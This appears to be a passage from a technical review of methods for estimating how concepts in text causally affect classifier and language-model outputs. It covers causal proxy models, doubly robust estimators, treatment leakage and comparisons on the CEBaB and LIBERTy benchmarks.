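Apart from the token proxy for the LSTM, the proxies predict ratings about as well as the original models, and they explain their own predictions better than those of the originals. Wu and colleagues report the same improvement for proxies trained on sampled pairs, but their figures show it only for the hidden-state version. For the token version, the errors in explaining the proxy and the original are identical in all twelve comparisons (four models and three distances). Two different networks are unlikely to match exactly, so this may be a copying mistake.

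The two models can make different mistakes even if their scores are equal, so an engineer would want to know how often their predictions agree. The proxy's explanation of its own predictions is also inexact, because its output with the token appended is a separate prediction that isn't guaranteed to match what the proxy would output for the edited review.

*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) suggests when such self-explanations can be trusted. The study trained the language model Qwen3-8B to predict how its answer would change without a certain cue, such as a hint in a multiple-choice question. The correct answers for these predictions came from the model as it was before training. As in the causal proxy models, a second loss kept the model's ordinary behaviour close to the original's.

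The model's behaviour still drifted a little during training. When the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the trained model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for judgements of people's conduct and 63% for refusals. Without the imitation loss, its explanations matched the original model's behaviour better than its own. The imitation loss may therefore help a proxy explain its own behaviour as well as keep its predictions accurate.

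Guo and colleagues also copied the model's activations from one question to another. Copies that changed its answer also tended to change its explanation. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the second loss. This suggests that the explanation depends on much of the same computation as the answer.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) takes the idea of an explainable replacement further by building concept attribution into the language model itself. But only whoever runs a model can replace it. An outside auditor who wants to know how a bank's model treats applicants needs to estimate the effects on that model, however explainable a substitute may be.

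### A good imitation can still give the wrong effects

A surrogate can match every observed output of a classifier and still be wrong about the effects of interventions. In the example of cars and parking signs, two classifiers can give every photograph the same score even though a car affects only one classifier's score. A surrogate trained on those scores must therefore be wrong about the car's effect on at least one of the classifiers.

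*DiConStruct* (2024) trains a surrogate in the form of a structural causal model. The surrogate predicts the concepts from the input, passes them through a causal graph and predicts the classifier's score. The analyst can then set a concept's value and calculate its total effect, including the part that passes through other concepts.

The tests measure fidelity, which is one minus the average difference between the classifier's scores and the surrogate's. On a task of recognising warblers, one version of the surrogate reached 94.3%. But only 12.6% of the birds were warblers, so if the classifier's average score is close to that, a surrogate that always output zero would reach about 87%. Another version reached 98.8%, but it receives the classifier's score as an input.

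Neither figure measures the error in the concept effects. The effects depend on the causal graph, which *DiConStruct* infers from data with standard algorithms, and on having a complete set of concepts. Two graphs with opposite arrows between age and grey hair could give equally high fidelity but very different total effects.

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) recommends simple surrogates that use the explanation's own concept importances and must match all of the model's outputs. This makes it harder for extra parameters to mask a poor explanation, but matching observed outputs still doesn't test whether the surrogate predicts the effects of interventions.

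Causal proxy models are better protected because they train on the classifier's outputs for changed inputs, but only for the kinds of change in their training data. Wu and colleagues' training pairs change one of four aspects at a time, so the proxy has no token for prices, and its training doesn't determine what it should output when an analyst appends two tokens at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which treats explanations as surrogate models, warns that surrogates can fit the observed data equally well and still disagree arbitrarily on new data.

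Two hidden-state proxies disagree in this way. Wu and colleagues measured how much each slot contributed to a positive rating for a review that complained about the music and decor but praised the waiters and the pasta. The food slot contributed +1.11 in a proxy trained without the label-reading task and −0.88 in one trained with it. Yet both proxies predicted a neutral rating, and the task makes little difference to the error on CEBaB.

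The slots also don't separate the aspects completely. In the first of these proxies, the word "delicious" contributed to the rating through the service slot. When Wu and colleagues set the food slot to "unknown" to remove food's influence, the correlation between food labels and predicted ratings fell by 57.5%, but the correlations for other aspects changed too.

### Training data and the cost of a new proxy

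A proxy also learns the errors in its training pairs. If editors who make a review more positive about service also tend to delete complaints about prices, the proxy's estimate for service will include the effect of removing those complaints. Testing on CEBaB would not reveal this, because the same pool of workers wrote the test edits, which probably contain the same errors.

The proxies trained on sampled pairs also relied indirectly on human edits. Wu and colleagues used the cosine error on CEBaB's development set, which consists of human-edited pairs, to decide when to stop training. An analyst without such pairs would need another way to decide. Wu and colleagues also used test-set results to choose the layer and slot size for the hidden-state version, so its errors on new reviews may be somewhat higher than reported.

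Each explained model needs its own proxy, whereas an analyst can reuse the same rewritten texts for any number of models. The method also starts from a copy of the explained model, so it requires access to the weights, which many companies don't release. It can start from a different model, but this may be less accurate.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict whether removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would change Qwen3-8B's answer, and to what. A trained copy of Qwen3-8B got both parts right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, a similarly sized model from another family. Without this training, Qwen3-8B did so 8.9% of the time, mainly because it rarely predicted that its answer would change.

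The hint is an unusually easy concept because deleting it gives an exact counterfactual, but the best explainer was still wrong about one question in six. Li and colleagues say that when the stakes are high, people should always check such explanations with more rigorous methods, such as running the original model on changed inputs.

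## Text as a treatment, and what carries over to explaining language models

Social scientists study how properties of a text affect its readers, much as CaCE measures how a concept affects a classifier. They ask, for example, whether a polite complaint gets a faster reply than a rude one, or whether voters prefer a candidate whose biography mentions military service. The treatment is one property of the text, and the outcome is the reader's response. As with classifiers, the effect is hard to isolate because a text has many properties at once, and polite complaints may also be clearer or longer than rude ones.

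### Finding treatments in candidate biographies

In *Discovery of Treatments from Text Corpora*, Fong and Grimmer (2016) studied what voters like in a candidate without deciding beforehand which features to test. They randomly assigned candidates' Wikipedia biographies to voters in a survey, who each rated up to four biographies from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Imai and Nakamura (2024) later reused the data in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, and they count 1,246 biographies and 1,886 voters.

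Fong and Grimmer split the biographies and their ratings into two sets. They used a statistical model on the first set to find yes-or-no features that explained both the wording of the biographies and the ratings. They then labelled the biographies in the second set with those features and estimated each feature's effect by regression. Military service and advanced degrees raised the ratings, while being a lawyer or a career politician lowered them.

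The features are yes-or-no because an ordinary topic model gives each text shares of several topics that add up to one, so a biography can't contain more about the army without containing less about something else. The split also matters because learning the features from data can lead to overfitting or make the effect impossible to identify, as Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018) warn in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*.

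Random assignment ensures that the people who read about veterans don't differ systematically from the other readers, but the veterans' biographies may still differ from the others in more than military service. Fong and Grimmer's proof therefore assumes that their features capture everything in a text that affects the rating, and that every combination of features can occur. If veterans' biographies tend to be longer and length is not among the features, the regression attributes the effect of length to military service.

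### Writers, readers and labels

A writer and a reader may disagree about whether a complaint is polite. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (Pryzant, Card and colleagues, 2020) therefore distinguishes what the writer intends, what the reader perceives, and the label that a classifier or word list assigns. The paper aims to estimate the effect of the writer's intention, because an experimenter could change it by telling people to write politely. But the writer's other choices are unrecorded confounders.

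Their solution starts from the reader, who responds only to what the text conveys. They prove that the effect of perceived politeness can be identified and equals the effect of intended politeness under three conditions:

- The text contains all the confounders.
- Readers perceive what writers intend.
- Polite and rude versions both occur at every level of the other perceived properties.

The second condition fails if a writer means "with respect" sincerely and the reader takes it as sarcasm.

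Pryzant and colleagues also work out what happens when the labels are wrong. Among texts that are alike in other respects, let ε₀ be the share of "polite" labels that are wrong and ε₁ the share of "rude" labels that are wrong. The estimated effect is then

true effect × (1 − ε₀ − ε₁)

averaged over the kinds of text. If the shares are 10% and 20%, an effect of 0.20 shrinks to 0.14. The sign stays correct as long as the labels are better than chance and politeness doesn't help in some texts and hurt in others. The same formula explains why mislabelling 10% of the cars in the street photographs reduced their estimated effect from 0.05 to 0.02.

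The formula assumes correct adjustment for the rest of the text. The TextCause estimator uses the language model DistilBERT to predict each text's outcome with and without the property, then averages the differences.

### When the text determines the treatment

Adjusting for the whole text violates overlap, because the text determines whether it is polite. Gui and Veitch argue that this violation is only apparent. They divide a text into three parts: X_A depends only on the writer's politeness, X_Z only on other properties such as the topic, and X_AZ on both. A closing "thank you" might belong to X_A. If X_Z and X_AZ don't fully determine whether the text is polite, polite and rude texts with the same X_Z and X_AZ can still be compared.

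The estimand they choose is a controlled direct effect:

E{ E[Y | X_AZ, X_Z, do(A = 1)] − E[Y | X_AZ, X_Z, do(A = 0)] | A = 1 }

Here A is 1 for a polite text, and the outer average covers only the polite texts. The effect excludes any influence of politeness that passes through X_AZ. For example, if politeness leads people to explain a mortgage problem more fully, the effect doesn't include the benefit of the fuller explanation.

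Nobody observes the three parts separately, but Gui and Veitch show that two numbers per text are enough:

η(X) = (Q(0, X), Q(1, X))

These are the expected outcomes if the text were rude and if it were polite. Suppose a complaint about a mortgage and one about a bank fee would each have a 60% chance of a timely reply if rude and an 80% chance if polite. The analyst can then compare a polite version of one with a rude version of the other, even if their wording is very different.

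The estimator has three steps:

1. Train DistilBERT with two outputs, one that learns to predict outcomes from the polite texts and one from the rude texts. A third output learns to predict politeness, which discourages the network from discarding confounders.
2. Estimate g, the probability that a text with a given pair of predictions is polite.
3. Average the following quantity over all texts, where p is the share of polite texts:

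A(Y − Q₀)/p − (1 − A)(Y − Q₀) · g/[p(1 − g)]

The first term compares each polite text's outcome with the prediction for a rude version. The second corrects that prediction using the rude texts, whose outcomes are known. If Q₀ is 0.05 too low for rude texts that resemble the polite ones, the first term is 0.05 too high and the second subtracts the excess. With this correction, the final error depends on the product of the errors in Q and g, so neither has to be very accurate.

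Gui and Veitch tested the method on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music, with simulated outcomes and a true effect of either 1 or 0. Across eight settings, the average bias was between 0.002 and 0.114. Using the predicted outcomes without the correction gave a bias of 0.076 to 0.563 and was less biased in only one setting. The corrected method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 57% to 87% of the time, but the uncorrected method's did so at most 2% of the time.

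Gui and Veitch then estimated how politeness affects whether a company answers a consumer complaint within 15 days. Polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely to get a timely answer, but after adjustment, politeness had an estimated positive effect of 20 points, with an interval from 17 to 23. They find the positive effect intuitive. Because the adjustment reverses the sign, however, the conclusion depends on the network having separated politeness from everything else. The output that predicts outcomes for rude texts is trained only on rude texts, so it is not guaranteed to ignore polite wording such as "thank you" when applied to a polite text.

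### Isolating one property from the rest

Lin and colleagues distinguish two effects that studies of text often mix up. The natural effect of politeness includes whatever usually accompanies it. The isolated effect requires the rest of the text to have the same distribution in the polite and rude groups. Here is an invented set of 100 complaints in which the only other relevant property is whether the complaint is detailed:

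| Complaint | Number | Timely replies | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite, detailed | 40 | 90% | 1.25 |
| Polite, vague | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Rude, detailed | 10 | 80% | 5 |
| Rude, vague | 40 | 40% | 1.25 |

Politeness adds 10 percentage points to the reply rate whether or not the complaint is detailed, so the isolated effect is 0.10. The natural effect is larger, 0.82 − 0.48 = 0.34, because most polite complaints are also detailed.

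One way to recover 0.10 is to weight each complaint by the inverse of the probability of its tone, given its level of detail. Of the 50 detailed complaints, 40 are polite, so each of those 40 gets a weight of 50/40 = 1.25. After weighting, half of the complaints in each tone group are detailed, and the reply rates are 0.70 and 0.60. Another way is to fit an outcome model g(a, z) that predicts the reply rate from tone a and the other properties z, then average g(1, z) − g(0, z) over all the complaints.

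Lin and colleagues combine the two:

effect = E[g(1, z) − g(0, z)] + E[γ · (Y − g(a, z))]

where γ is the weight, with a minus sign for rude complaints. Suppose the outcome model ignores detail and predicts 0.82 for every polite complaint and 0.48 for every rude one. The first term is then 0.34. The polite complaints contribute 0.5 × 0.08 − 0.5 × 0.32 = −0.12 to the second term, and the rude ones contribute another −0.12, so the result is 0.34 − 0.24 = 0.10.

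If the outcome model is right instead, its errors average zero within each kind of complaint, so even wrong weights don't bias the estimate. Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust. It doesn't help if both the outcome model and the weights are wrong. With the faulty outcome model and equal weights for all the complaints, the estimate is 0.34 again.

In real texts, z has to stand for everything except the property of interest. A detailed representation predicts outcomes better but is more likely to reveal the treatment. In Lin and colleagues' study of Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, the MPNet embedding had much worse overlap than any other representation. Reducing it to 200 numbers improved the overlap with little loss of accuracy, and moved the estimate into the range found by a clinical trial. But all the estimates were very uncertain, so this is only weak evidence that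 the shorter representation is better.

### Treatment leakage

*Conceptualizing Treatment Leakage in Text-based Causal Inference* (2022) defines leakage as a dependence between the text and the treatment that remains once the confounders are known. Leakage also occurs when the text is only a control. For example, *Regularizing Treatment Leakage for LLM-based Uplift Estimation* (Feng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses product titles, among other inputs, to predict which products will respond to a discount. If someone adds "clearance" to a title after deciding on the discount, the title reveals the treatment.

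Feng and colleagues penalise their network for retaining information about the treatment. The penalty raised their ranking score by 0.165 when they added an artificial leak to marketing data, and lowered it by 0.001 without the leak. They call these results exploratory because they come from five runs on one dataset.

When a property of the text is itself the treatment, leakage is hard to avoid. Neubrander and colleagues recommend masking the words that define the treatment, and they measured the effect of leakage in 1,000 simulations with topic models. With unmasked texts, 99.98% of the documents had an estimated treatment probability below 0.1 or above 0.9. Masking reduced this share to 1.7% and lowered the bias of the weighting estimator from 0.090 to 0.009, for a true effect of 0.5.

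They also tried LEACE, a method that erases all linear information about a concept from a representation. It restored overlap, but the bias was 0.110, the same as with no adjustment, because LEACE had also removed the information that the adjustment needed.

Another test used real Amazon reviews with simulated yes-or-no outcomes:

| Method | Bias, weaker confounding | Bias, stronger confounding | Texts with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 |
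|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.151 | 0.235 | – |
| TextCause | 0.153 | 0.237 | – |
| Gui and Veitch, extreme probabilities capped | 0.169 | 0.191 | 2% |
| Masking | 0.029 | 0.100 | 96–98% |

The test suits masking because a word list defined the treatment and the masking covered the same words. Properties like politeness have no complete word list. On real consumer complaints, the estimated effect of hedging compared with confident wording was −0.006 with masking (interval −0.035 to 0.023). The unadjusted difference was −0.033.

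### Generating the texts

Researchers can also have a language model write the texts, which gives them more control. Imai and Nakamura have Llama 3 write candidate biographies, or repeat existing ones word for word, and record the model's internal representation of each. With the randomness switched off, the full representation determines the text, so it also contains the confounders. Asking for a candidate with military experience isn't enough to remove confounding, because the model may also change other details that tend to go with a military career.

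They train a network to compress the representation using only the voters' ratings. They then estimate how likely a biography with a given compressed representation is to mention military service, and combine the two models in a doubly robust estimate. They keep the treatment out of the first step because they argue that a network trained to predict it, like Gui and Veitch's, puts the treatment back into the controls. In simulations, their estimator had less bias than the earlier methods, and its confidence intervals were about as reliable as they should be. They found a significant average effect of military experience when they applied the estimator to the voters' actual ratings.

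Neubrander and colleagues suggest the opposite risk, that leaving the treatment out of training does too little to make a network retain information about confounders. TextCause also leaves it out, and in their results it did no better than making no adjustment. The two studies use different representations and final estimators, so they don't settle whether a network should learn to predict the treatment.

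In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) look for treatments inside the language model. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They find features that distinguish, for example, civil from uncivil comments at Californian council meetings, then strengthen one feature while the model writes a response to an existing text.

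They did this with three models, three datasets and 25 strengths of intervention, which produced 607,500 texts. The treated texts were the fifth in which the feature was strongest, and the untreated texts were the fifth in which it was weakest. Ordinary text embeddings predicted almost perfectly which group a text belonged to, so adjusting for them removed the overlap between the groups. Residualization addresses this by predicting each number in the embedding from the treatment and subtracting the prediction. In simulations with a true average effect of 5, it substantially reduced the bias.

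These simulations can't show that residualization preserves confounders, because Feldman and colleagues generated the outcomes from the residualized embeddings. With a yes-or-no treatment, the subtraction gives both groups the same average on every number. Applied to the 100 complaints, it would turn "detailed" into a variable R that is uncorrelated with politeness, and a linear regression would give

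reply rate = 0.48 + 0.34 · polite + 0.40 · R

The coefficient on politeness is the natural effect, 0.34, not the isolated effect, 0.10. Gao and Chen's pseudo-concepts fail to remove confounding for the same reason. Feldman and colleagues reduce the risk by using only original texts that produced both treated and untreated versions. But if strengthening civility also makes a response longer, the residualized estimate of civility's effect would still include the effect of the extra length.

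### Searching for the most influential feature

In *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, Wibisono and Wang (2026) return to Fong and Grimmer's question of which feature to study. Their example is an instructor who wants a course description that attracts more students. Almost no description occurs twice, so the effect of one exact description can't be estimated. No university would want to use the same description for every course, either.

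They instead give each description a score f between ε and 1 − ε for how strongly it shows a feature, such as formality. The "formal" average weights each description by f, and the "informal" average weights it by 1 − f. A description with a score of 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with 0.1 in the first average, and a ninth as much in the second. Every description contributes to both averages, which guarantees overlap. The method then searches for the score with the largest effect, and can limit the search to features that the instructor can change, such as style but not subject.

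This solves the overlap problem by changing what is estimated. If formal descriptions also tend to be shorter, the two averages reflect differences in length as well as formality, so the result is closer to a natural effect than an isolated one. It may still be useful for choosing what to test next, but an instructor who made a short description more formal might not see the predicted change in enrolment.

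### Replacing the reader with a model

Some of these problems disappear when the reader is a model. Differences between readers can't bias the comparison, because the same model scores every text, and a deterministic model gives its exact score in one run. Fong and Grimmer's voters could supply at most 7,544 ratings, whereas an analyst can run a model on every biography and on several edited versions of each. The analyst can also choose at random which texts to edit, or score both the original and edited versions of every text, as the rewriting methods do.

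Pryzant and colleagues' distinction between intention and perception still matters. The writer's intention is a concept in the world, and the model's internal representation is closest to the reader's perception. The two can differ, as when a sentiment classifier scores the sarcastic review "Lovely service, we only waited an hour" as praise. Changing the waiter's behaviour would then have a different effect from changing the classifier's representation of good service.

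Random editing doesn't solve the problem of correlated wording, since an instruction to make a complaint polite may also make it longer. Politeness also remains a vague treatment, because adding "please" and deleting an insult may affect a model differently.

Leakage gets worse if the analyst relies on adjustment instead of editing. For a polite text, Q(1, X) is the model's actual score, while Q(0, X) is a guess at the score of a version without the politeness, which nobody has run through the model. Taking the controls from the explained model's last layer can be worse still. Texts with identical controls would then always get the same score, so the estimated effect would be zero, as it would be after adjusting for every pixel of a photograph.

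Researchers have already used several of these ideas to explain models, including propensity-score matching, rewriting, and the S-learner, which uses an outcome model without the weights. Gui and Veitch, Lin and colleagues, and Feldman and colleagues tested their estimators on outcomes other than model outputs, including reply times, weight loss and simulated numbers, so we can't infer from their results how accurately these estimators would measure a concept's effect on a model.

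Such estimators would be most useful to someone who can't run the model, such as an auditor who has only a bank's archive of application letters and their scores. The auditor could adjust for the rest of each letter with weights and an outcome model, but would need controls detailed enough to include the confounders without revealing the treatment. An auditor with access to the model could avoid that problem by editing the letters and rescoring them.

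## How the estimators compare when the effect is known

Researchers measure an estimator's error against a reference effect, and every way of obtaining that reference leaves some uncertainty. Goyal and colleagues knew the exact effect for their images of coloured bars because they controlled the program that drew them, but an estimator that works on them may fail on photographs.

CEBaB, the restaurant benchmark, uses human edits, which are more realistic but only approximate what the diner would have written. LIBERTy's references are exact for the causal model used to generate its texts, but that model is invented, and the language model that writes the texts may leave out some of the concepts it was told to include.

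### The first comparison, on CEBaB

In 2022, Abraham and colleagues compared six explanation methods with Approx, a simple baseline that picks a real review with the right labels. Two of the six are new here. ConceptSHAP divides credit among concepts using Shapley values. INLP repeatedly trains a linear classifier to detect a concept in the model's representation and removes the direction that the classifier uses.

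The table shows the errors for BERT on five-star ratings. "Random" is the difference between two random sets of probabilities.

| Method | Uses labels of all aspects | Knows the new value | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approx | Yes | Yes | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-learner | Yes | Yes | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| ConExp | No | Yes | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| INLP | No | No | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
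| CausaLM | No | No | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | No | No | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | No | No | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random | No | No | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The baseline was clearly best at capturing the size of effects, but it roughly tied with INLP on direction. On L2 distance, which combines the two, the S-learner beat the baseline for all four models explained. Abraham and colleagues still conclude that the baseline was best at capturing both direction and size.

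The L2 errors also make the estimators look better than they are. For an LSTM, an older type of network, CausaLM's L2 error and norm difference were both 0.76, and its cosine distance was 1.00. An estimate of almost no effect would produce this pattern, yet CausaLM still beat the baseline, whose L2 error was 0.86. The baseline did much better when the ratings had only two classes. Its L2 error for BERT was 0.19, compared with 0.31 for the S-learner and TCAV and more than 0.5 for the rest.

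The methods also don't all use the same information about each change. TCAV gives the same estimate whether the food gets better or worse. If a test contains both changes equally often, that estimate has the right direction about half the time, so its cosine distance will almost certainly be near 1. INLP and CausaLM can only estimate the effect of removing a concept, so they give the same estimate for replacing bad food with good food as for deleting the complaint. The comparison therefore shows which methods are useful for the task as Abraham and colleagues set it up, but it is a poor test of how well TCAV or INLP does what its designers intended.

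### How LIBERTy produces its references

Toker and colleagues built three datasets of texts that average 310 to 350 words, much longer than most restaurant reviews.

| Dataset | Text | What the model predicts | Concepts | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | No, verbal or physical violence | Gender, age, race, years of nursing, licence, department, seniority | 1,317 |
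| Disease detection | Post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | Seven symptoms, such as fever and headache | 932 |
| CV screening | Personal statement | One of three levels of quality | Gender, age, race, education, socioeconomic background, volunteering, work experience, certificates | 998 |

The causal graph for workplace violence comes from a study of nurses in Minnesota. In the disease data, causation runs from the label to the concepts, because the disease causes the symptoms.

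Each concept has an equation. For a nurse's department, it is

department = round(0.5 · gender + 0.4 · race + 0.4 + noise)

with the result limited to the range 0 to 3. Gender is 1 for a man, and race is 0 for an African American nurse. If the noise is 0.7, a man gets 1.6, which rounds to 2, the code for psychiatry. To create the counterfactual, the program keeps the noise at 0.7 and sets gender to 0. The result is 1.1, which rounds to 1, so the nurse now works in intensive care.

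GPT-4o then writes the interview again from the new values. It uses the same template, which sets the structure of the conversation, and the same persona, a few facts about the nurse's life. Templates and personas keep the two versions similar while giving different nurses different stories. The templates for the disease posts come from 1,310 real Reddit posts.

Coding race as a number from 0 to 3 makes little sense as a description of the world. Toker and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter, because the benchmark tests whether a method can find the effects on a model, whatever process produced the texts. That is a fair defence of the reference effects, but the methods could still rank differently if a more realistic process produced the texts.

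The writing step adds some uncertainty too. Thirteen people checked samples of the texts and could find or infer 94.2% of the concept values, but only 84.7% in the CVs, so a change in volunteering, for example, may not show up in some statements. Other details can also change. In one published pair with the change of gender and department described above, the nurse's lines are labeled "James" in the original and "Nurse" in the counterfactual, and the reference effect includes the explained model's response to that difference.

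### Which methods came closest

Toker and colleagues used the methods to explain five models. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen-2.5 on each task, and gave Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o only instructions. The methods had 500 texts per dataset to learn from and no counterfactual pairs.

The error in the table is the mean of the three distances, averaged over the datasets. Order-faithfulness measures how often the estimates correctly rank two concept changes to the same text by how much each raises the score for a given class. It is 1 for a perfect method and would be about 0.5 for random guesses. Pairs of changes with nearly equal effects count as much as pairs with very different ones.

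| Method | DeBERTa | T5 | Qwen-2.5 | Llama-3.1 | GPT-4o | Mean error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, embedding fine-tuned on the task | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching, predicted concept probabilities | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching, predicted concept labels (Approx) | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
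| Matching, Sentence Transformer | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, DeBERTa without fine-tuning | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Rewriting by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.49 |

Matching with the fine-tuned embedding performed best by a wide margin, but it got about a quarter of the orderings wrong. LEACE, which erases a concept from the model's representation, was suitable only for the disease posts and the three fine-tuned models. In those tests, its error was 0.65, compared with 0.29 for matching with the fine-tuned embedding.

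A method that always answers "no effect" would be a useful baseline. Toker and colleagues don't report its error, but one can estimate it from the average effects they publish. If its undefined cosine distance counts as 1, the error would be between 0.54 and 0.57. Rewriting was no better, at 0.55. For GPT-4o on CVs, the baseline's error would be about 0.50. The fine-tuned embedding also scored 0.50, the other matching methods did worse, and rewriting did best, at 0.43.

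Some of the scores for rewriting are hard to explain. For example, its order-faithfulness for Llama-3.1 on disease posts was 0.10, far below chance. Exact ties could cause this, since an estimated difference of zero has no sign to compare with the reference, but Toker and colleagues don't discuss it.

The choice of prompt may also have made Gemini somewhat less accurate. Toker and colleagues tested four prompts and chose the one that specifies which concepts are confounders and which are mediators. They called it the best, but its error was 0.57, compared with 0.54 for a prompt called "Fix All". Despite its name, the printed version of "Fix All" includes a statement that other concepts may need adjusting. The 0.03 difference in error is too small to change the overall ranking.

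For global explanations, the methods ranked whole concepts by importance. The fine-tuned embedding put about 84% of pairs in the right order, compared with 62% for rewriting and 41% for ConceptSHAP. ConceptSHAP, which was tested only on the three fine-tuned models, measures how much a concept contributes to a model's accuracy, so there is no strong reason to expect its ranking to match the causal effects.

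### Do the references favour language models?

On CEBaB, Gat and colleagues had found the opposite ranking, with rewriting well ahead of every matching method. People wrote CEBaB's reference counterfactuals, so rewriting's lead there can't come from an unfair advantage that a language model has when another language model wrote the references. Such an advantage should also have helped rewriting on LIBERTy, where GPT-4o wrote the references, but rewriting came near the bottom.

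A third test comes from the tweets for which Gat and colleagues had GPT-4 write the references. ChatGPT's rewrites had an error about 35% lower than the best matching method there, compared with 38% lower on CEBaB when ChatGPT also worked from instructions alone. If it helped much that a language model wrote both the rewrites and the references, ChatGPT's lead should have been larger on the tweets. The lead should also have been larger because every match had to come from a tweet on a different subject.

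How the references were made seems to matter more than whether a person or a model made them. CEBaB's workers and GPT-4 both edited an existing text, as a rewriter does. LIBERTy's process generates the text again from a list of concept values, some of which have changed because of the intervention. Gemini isn't given the noise, so it can't infer that this particular nurse would have worked in another department if she had been a man. Toker and colleagues go further and say that evaluation against human edits measures how well a method mimics human editing, which is an overstatement. A human edit that changes only the service is a reasonable reference for the direct effect of what a review says about service, but a poor one for an effect that includes everything else a ruder waiter would change.

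LIBERTy's texts are also longer and its concepts affect one another, so comparing the two benchmarks can't isolate the cause of the different rankings. A direct test would be to rank the estimators on the same texts with each kind of reference and see whether the ranking changes.

### What decides the ranking

Counterfactual pairs make a large difference to methods that can learn from them. On CEBaB, the causal proxy models of Wu and colleagues were much more accurate with human-written pairs than with sampled ones, and the best rewriter in the tests by Gat and colleagues was also trained on human edits. Methods tested on LIBERTy don't get such pairs, because analysts rarely have them. LIBERTy also leaves out the causal proxy models and the embedding that Gat and colleagues trained for matching, so its best method hasn't been compared there with two of the strongest methods from CEBaB.

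An embedding also works better when it comes from a model similar to the one being explained. The best embedding on LIBERTy is a DeBERTa model fine-tuned on the same task as the explained models. Its lead over Approx was 0.22 when it explained DeBERTa but only 0.05 when it explained GPT-4o. An auditor of a commercial model should expect a lead closer to 0.05.

Abraham and colleagues suggested that a close connection to the original model matters, because INLP, which edits that model, got the direction of effects on BERT right more often than CausaLM, which trains a new one. Their GPT-2 results don't fit this explanation, since CausaLM did better, with a cosine distance of 0.82 against INLP's 1.00. Similarity to the original model also doesn't explain why a fine-tuned embedding performed best on LIBERTy, even for GPT-4o, but did no better than random matching on CEBaB.

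Concept labels clearly help, but there is less evidence that small improvements in their accuracy matter. The classifiers that supplied LIBERTy's labels were right 90% to 96% of the time. Matching on their full probabilities instead of only the most likely labels keeps information about uncertain labels, but it reduced the error only from 0.45 to 0.44. With labels this accurate, the shortage of close matches is probably a larger problem than labeling errors, as it was on CEBaB.

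### How strongly the models respond to demographic concepts

Toker and colleagues also use the reference pairs to measure the models themselves. For each text, they add up the absolute changes in all the class probabilities, then average these sums over texts. The "equations" column shows the same quantity for the true label in their causal model.

| Dataset and concept | Equations | Qwen-2.5 | Llama-3.1 | GPT-4o |
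|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV: age | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| CV: race | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| CV: gender | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Violence: age | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Violence: gender | 1.27 | 1.31 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Violence: race | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| Violence: department | 1.23 | 1.31 | 0.23 | 1.20 |

Toker and colleagues report that proprietary models respond much less to demographic concepts, and attribute this to post-training, when developers shape a model's behaviour. GPT-4o is the only proprietary model they tested. It responds weakly to age and gender, but in the violence data it responds more strongly to race than any other model.

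That response may be to the nurse's department rather than to race itself, because race affects department in the equations and GPT-4o responds strongly to department. Pairs in which only race changed would help separate the two, as with gender and education in the CVs.

Llama-3.1 responds weakly to every concept in the violence data, so its low figures there aren't evidence that it handles demographic concepts differently. Part of the gap also has a simpler explanation than post-training, which is that Qwen-2.5 was trained on texts in which age and gender affected the label, while Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o were not. Testing one model before and after post-training would better measure the effect of post-training.

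### Evaluations since LIBERTy

Later work in 2026 has mostly addressed other questions. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, reuse LIBERTy's disease posts to draw a graph of how a language model gets from the concepts it perceives to its diagnosis. The model rewrites each post in a chain of small steps, and the method keeps a rewrite only if the intended concept changed and no more than one or two others did. There is no true graph to compare theirs with, so they test whether each concept's parents in the graph predict it well. A good score on that test doesn't show that the method estimates effects accurately.

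*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) compares the effects of concepts on a model's answers with the importance the model's explanations give them. It rescales the effects within each question, and warns that this can make a tiny difference look large when no concept has much effect. Order-faithfulness has a similar weakness, because it gives the order of two negligible effects the same weight as the order of two large ones.

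*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) objects to tests that change one concept at a time, because they can miss how concepts act in combination. It instead compares real cases that differ in a few features, which can reveal these combined effects. But when two cases differ in three features, the change in the model's output can't be attributed to any one of them without further comparisons.
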